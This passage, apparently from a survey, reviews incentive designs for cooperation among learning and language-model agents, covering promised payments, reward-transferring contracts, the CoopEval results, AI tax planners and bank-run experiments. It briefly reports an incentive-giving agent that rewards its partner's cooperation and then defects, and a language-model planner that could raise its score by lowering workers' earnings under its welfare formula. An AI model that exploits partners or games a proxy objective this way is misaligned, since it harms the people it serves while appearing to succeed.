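The provider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now earns 13 or 6 on the fast server and 4 or 2 on the slow one, so it picks the fast server whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 earns 4 or 12 on the slow server and 3 or 6 on the fast one, so it picks the slow server. Because they choose different servers, the provider pays nothing. By the same reasoning, promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough.

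This works for free only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by departing from it alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of any outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each of two cooperators could gain 1 by defecting, so the provider has to pay 2 every time they cooperate. This payment is an ordinary reward, so it wastes payoff if part of it is lost in transfer.

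Free promises are therefore best suited to coordination problems. The collective risk dilemma is one, because when exactly half of the members contribute, any contributor who stops causes the disaster. In a single donation game, the threat of a fine could produce cooperation without any payment, but Monderer and Tennenholtz's provider cannot take payoff away.

The agents also have to believe that the provider would pay. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), which applies the method to public transport, points out that this requires a commitment to the payments and a way to verify the quantities in the contract. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that promises that cost the provider nothing are generally not enough when the agents have private information. Software can make observation easier, since an administrator who runs programs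 submitted by users can also read them.

The theory assumes only that players avoid an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, but this still requires them to respond to a payment that nobody has ever received. Players who copy high earners cannot do this, and agents that learn by trial and error must first receive the payment by chance. If each agent in the example kept trying the wrong server 5% of the time, the provider would pay an average of 0.95 units per round with promises of 10, or 0.24 with promises of 1 and 4. Language-model agents can read a promise in advance, although Teo's agents read the rules for punishment and did not contribute more as a result.

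### Contracts that only move payoff

A fine doesn't reduce the total reward if another player receives it. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them depending on their actions. The gains and losses from these transfers always add up to zero.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators lose 1 each and two defectors lose 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel out. Each player is then 0.5 better off cooperating, whatever the other does. A fine of 1.5 that nobody receives would give them the same reason to cooperate, but it would lower total welfare whenever somebody defected.

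| Outcome | Total, no incentive | Total, contract | Total, fine that nobody receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One cooperates | −3 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Both defect | −4 | −4 | −7 |

A contract removes the destroyed payoff from the welfare formula for punishment. The provider no longer spends anything on incentives, only on recording what the agents did and carrying out the transfers. In the API credits example, an agent that took too many calls would give credits to its teammates, and the team's total supply would stay the same.

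A contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In the example, each agent has reason to accept, because it loses 2 without the contract and 1 with it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every stable outcome has the highest possible total welfare. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any stage. Voluntary gifts don't have the same effect, because an agent that can decide afterwards whether to give has no reason to.

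The proof requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position before another agent makes an offer, and total welfare may fall. The single proposer also keeps the entire gain, leaving the others exactly as well off as without the contract. Total welfare doesn't measure this unfairness, and limiting transfers to prevent it may lower the total. Enforcing the contract also requires identifying who broke its terms, so judging errors still weaken the incentive to cooperate.

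Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents reached the best possible total reward at every group size. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for every step it was delayed, while the cars blocking its way lost only 1. The cars had no reason to make room unless the ambulance gave them points, and contracts greatly improved the total. Contracts did not help two agents harvesting apples on a large field, who rarely got in each other's way. The reported totals leave out the resources used to train the agents and enforce the contracts. The software enforced the contracts perfectly by changing the rewards automatically.

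### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, under these mechanisms:

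- With repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's record.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on how many players have done so.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For the last two, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted on the proposals. The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated population of users gradually switches to the models that earn the most.

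| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

None of these mechanisms destroys payoff or adds any from outside, so their gains increase total welfare before running costs. Contracts recovered 80% of the payoff that defection would have lost, and nearly all of it after users had switched models. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, which had no such mechanism, copying successful users eroded cooperation in large groups. Under contracts, mediation or repetition, the models that cooperated well also earned more, so copying increased cooperation.

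Contracts still lose something to negotiation, because each agent has to propose, vote, accept and then act, which makes four decisions instead of one. Tewolde and colleagues don't subtract this extra computation from the payoffs. It would matter a lot for a single small transaction and very little for a contract that covers thousands of them.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, most models proposed contracts that made cooperation the best choice only 50–67% of the time. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theory does not guarantee that agents will cooperate.

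### Providers that aim for welfare

In all these mechanisms, the agents or fixed rules determine the incentives. Another way to avoid the loss is to use a provider whose goal is total welfare, so that premise 4 no longer holds.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an early and influential example in which each agent learns to give rewards that change the others' behaviour in its own favour. Each agent tries to maximise what it earns from the game minus the rewards it gives away. In one game, an agent can collect 10 points at a door only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1 point. Pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total of 9 because the agent at the door learned to reward the one at the lever.

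An agent that optimizes only its own payoff can also use rewards to exploit others. When only one of two agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could give rewards, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The agents' combined payoff was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

The giver's objective therefore includes a deduction for the rewards it gives, but the totals Yang and colleagues report include only earnings from the game. This is the right measure if each reward takes as much from the giver as it adds to the recipient. *D3C* (2020), a study of a competing method, describes the deduction as an attempt to keep those two amounts roughly equal. *D3C* also casts doubt on one of the harder tests, in which agents have to clean a river before apples will grow. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary learners fell short of the best total in this game, but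 in *D3C* ordinary learners of a similar type reached it without incentives.

*The AI Economist* (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy whose workers adapt to them. Taxes only move money, but high rates can still reduce total welfare by discouraging work. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the planner reproduced the optimal tax from economic theory in a simple economy and produced higher welfare than the standard alternatives in more complex ones, even though workers learned to game the taxes. These welfare measures cover the workers but not the cost of running the planner.

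*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on how welfare is defined and on workers responding only in ways the simulation allows. The same caution applies to the *LLM Economist* by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), which uses language models for both the planner and the workers.

In that simulation, 100 workers based on Llama 3.1, a small open model, decided how many hours to work. The planner changed the tax rates once per tax year and learned from the results through its prompt. It reached 84.9% of the benchmark, the estimated maximum welfare, when instructed both to try new rates and to settle on good ones. It reached 77.9% without the instruction to try new rates and 63.0% without the instruction to settle. In longer runs with longer tax years, which gave workers more time to adjust, it reached 90.0%.

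The simulated government returns all tax revenue to workers in equal shares, so no money disappears. Karten and colleagues do not subtract anything for the planner's computation. Their welfare measure divides each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income, so it differs from a plain sum of utility. This gives more weight to low earners, but it also lets the planner raise its score by getting people to earn less, as long as their utility falls by a smaller proportion. A planner that aims for welfare can therefore lower total utility if its formula rewards something other than that total.

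### Bank runs and debt crises

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of paid and unpaid incentives for language-model agents. In its bank-run game, 15 depositors hold 15 units in a bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Those who stay until the end receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it must meet most withdrawals by selling assets for 0.85 that would later be worth 1.131. If too many depositors leave, the bank fails and the rest share what remains.

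The experiment tests three ways of getting depositors to stay and compares them with a game that has no such mechanism. Under paid commitments, an AI agent running the bank offers to pay depositors who promise to keep their money there. Under unpaid agreements, the agent asks for the same promise without offering payment, and depositors can leave after giving notice. Under coalitions, the depositors organise themselves, and members can leave only after a waiting period. The software enforces every promise.

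A second game replaces depositors with eight creditors, who decide whether to extend a loan or demand repayment before the borrower's assets mature. The table shows average welfare for the four models that Fu, Xu and Ren tested under three sets of economic conditions. The scale runs from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best. In the expansion, the bank and the borrower both start with more cash, and the bank's assets pay more.

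| Game and conditions | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run, expansion | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Bank run, normal | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Bank run, contraction | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Debt, expansion | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Debt, normal | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Debt, contraction | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

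Every mechanism raised average welfare in both games under all three conditions. Across all seven models under normal conditions, average bank-run welfare rose from 0.22 to 0.51 with paid commitments, 0.62 with unpaid agreements and 0.74 with coalitions. Results differed greatly between models. In the expansion, paid commitments raised welfare above 0.9 for three of the four models but left Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.09.

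These figures count what the provider pays and leave out only the computation. Welfare includes the bank's own payoff, so compensation is a transfer from the bank to its depositors, and promised compensation counts as a debt when the software checks whether the bank is solvent. On average across both games and a third one about crowdfunding, paid commitments raised the participants' scaled payoff from 0.40 to 0.69 but left the payoff of the bank, borrower or founder at about 0.35. The unpaid mechanisms raised the latter payoff to between 0.62 and 0.67.

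Paying depositors to stay can also make a bank more fragile. Under normal conditions, a bank that promises no compensation survives as long as withdrawals stay below about 8.5 of the 15 units. The balance-sheet figures imply that each unit of promised compensation lowers that limit by about 4.6. The bank can therefore afford only small offers, and Fu and colleagues found that these secured fewer commitments than the unpaid mechanisms did. In the expansion, the margin between the bank's assets and its debts to depositors is about three quarters larger, which may be why paid commitments did better there than unpaid agreements.

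Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory suggests a cheaper promise. If everyone else stays, a depositor receives 1.114 for staying and 1 for withdrawing, so staying is already an equilibrium. A provider could promise to compensate depositors who stay if the others run, and if depositors believed the promise, the provider would never have to pay. Deposit insurance works this way. In the experiment, by contrast, the bank pays compensation only if it survives. But a failing bank could not honour a promise to pay in a run, so the promise would have to come from an outside body with enough reserves.

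One result in the crowdfunding game fits the original prediction. With Claude Sonnet 5, no project was funded in five attempts without a mechanism, while all five attempts succeeded when the founder could pay investors to commit. But average welfare fell from 0.63 to 0.59. The payments were again only transfers, so they did not directly cause the loss. Money held in the project's fund earned no interest, and the lost interest can cancel the gain from a successful launch. The difference in welfare is small and based on five games per condition.

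Among experiments with language-model agents, this one comes closest to the missing comparison between groups with and without an AI provider, but the groups also differed in communication. Agents without a mechanism could not exchange messages, while the others learned who had committed, sometimes before making their own decision. Fu, Xu and Ren acknowledge that their design combines the effects of the promises and of this information. Depositors may have stayed partly because they knew that others would.

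### Transfers that leave nobody worse off

A provider that maximises total welfare may still make some agents worse off, and those agents may leave if participation is voluntary. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask how much welfare a provider can achieve if every agent must get at least its starting payoff and the provider can only move payoff between agents, without adding or keeping any money.

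In their two-agent example, the payoffs without intervention are 0 for agent 1 and −16 for agent 2. The highest possible total is −8, but reaching it would leave agent 1 with 12 and agent 2 with −20, so agent 2 would refuse. If the mediator moves 8 units from agent 1 to agent 2, they end up with 4 and −12, and each is 4 better off than without intervention.

In general, the mediator compensates agents that lose from the change, collects from those that gain, and divides the surplus in any proportion. It also adjusts the incentives around the target so that no agent gains by moving away from it. Yan and colleagues prove that when welfare is the unweighted sum of payoffs, the mediator can reach the highest total this way. If welfare gives some agents more weight than others and there are at least three agents, the mediator can reach the outcome with the highest weighted welfare among those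 whose unweighted total is no lower than at the start. With two agents, it has less freedom and may only be able to reach a worse outcome.

Giving one agent priority can leave that agent worse off, which Yan and colleagues call the agent priority paradox. In the example, the paper's conditions imply that once agent 2's payoff counts for more than about 71% of the weighted sum, the mediator chooses an outcome with no surplus to share. Agent 2 then stays at −16, whereas equal weights and an equal split would have given it −12.

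This is the strongest theoretical case against an unavoidable loss, but its assumptions are demanding. Each agent's payoff must show diminishing returns to its own action, which excludes the donation game and the standard public goods game. The agents must also keep adjusting their behaviour towards higher payoffs. The mediator has to know what each agent earned at the start and will earn at the target to set the right transfers. If agents could report these figures themselves, they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

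The mediator works for free in this model. In the two-agent example, it could charge at most the surplus of 8 before at least one agent would be better off without it.
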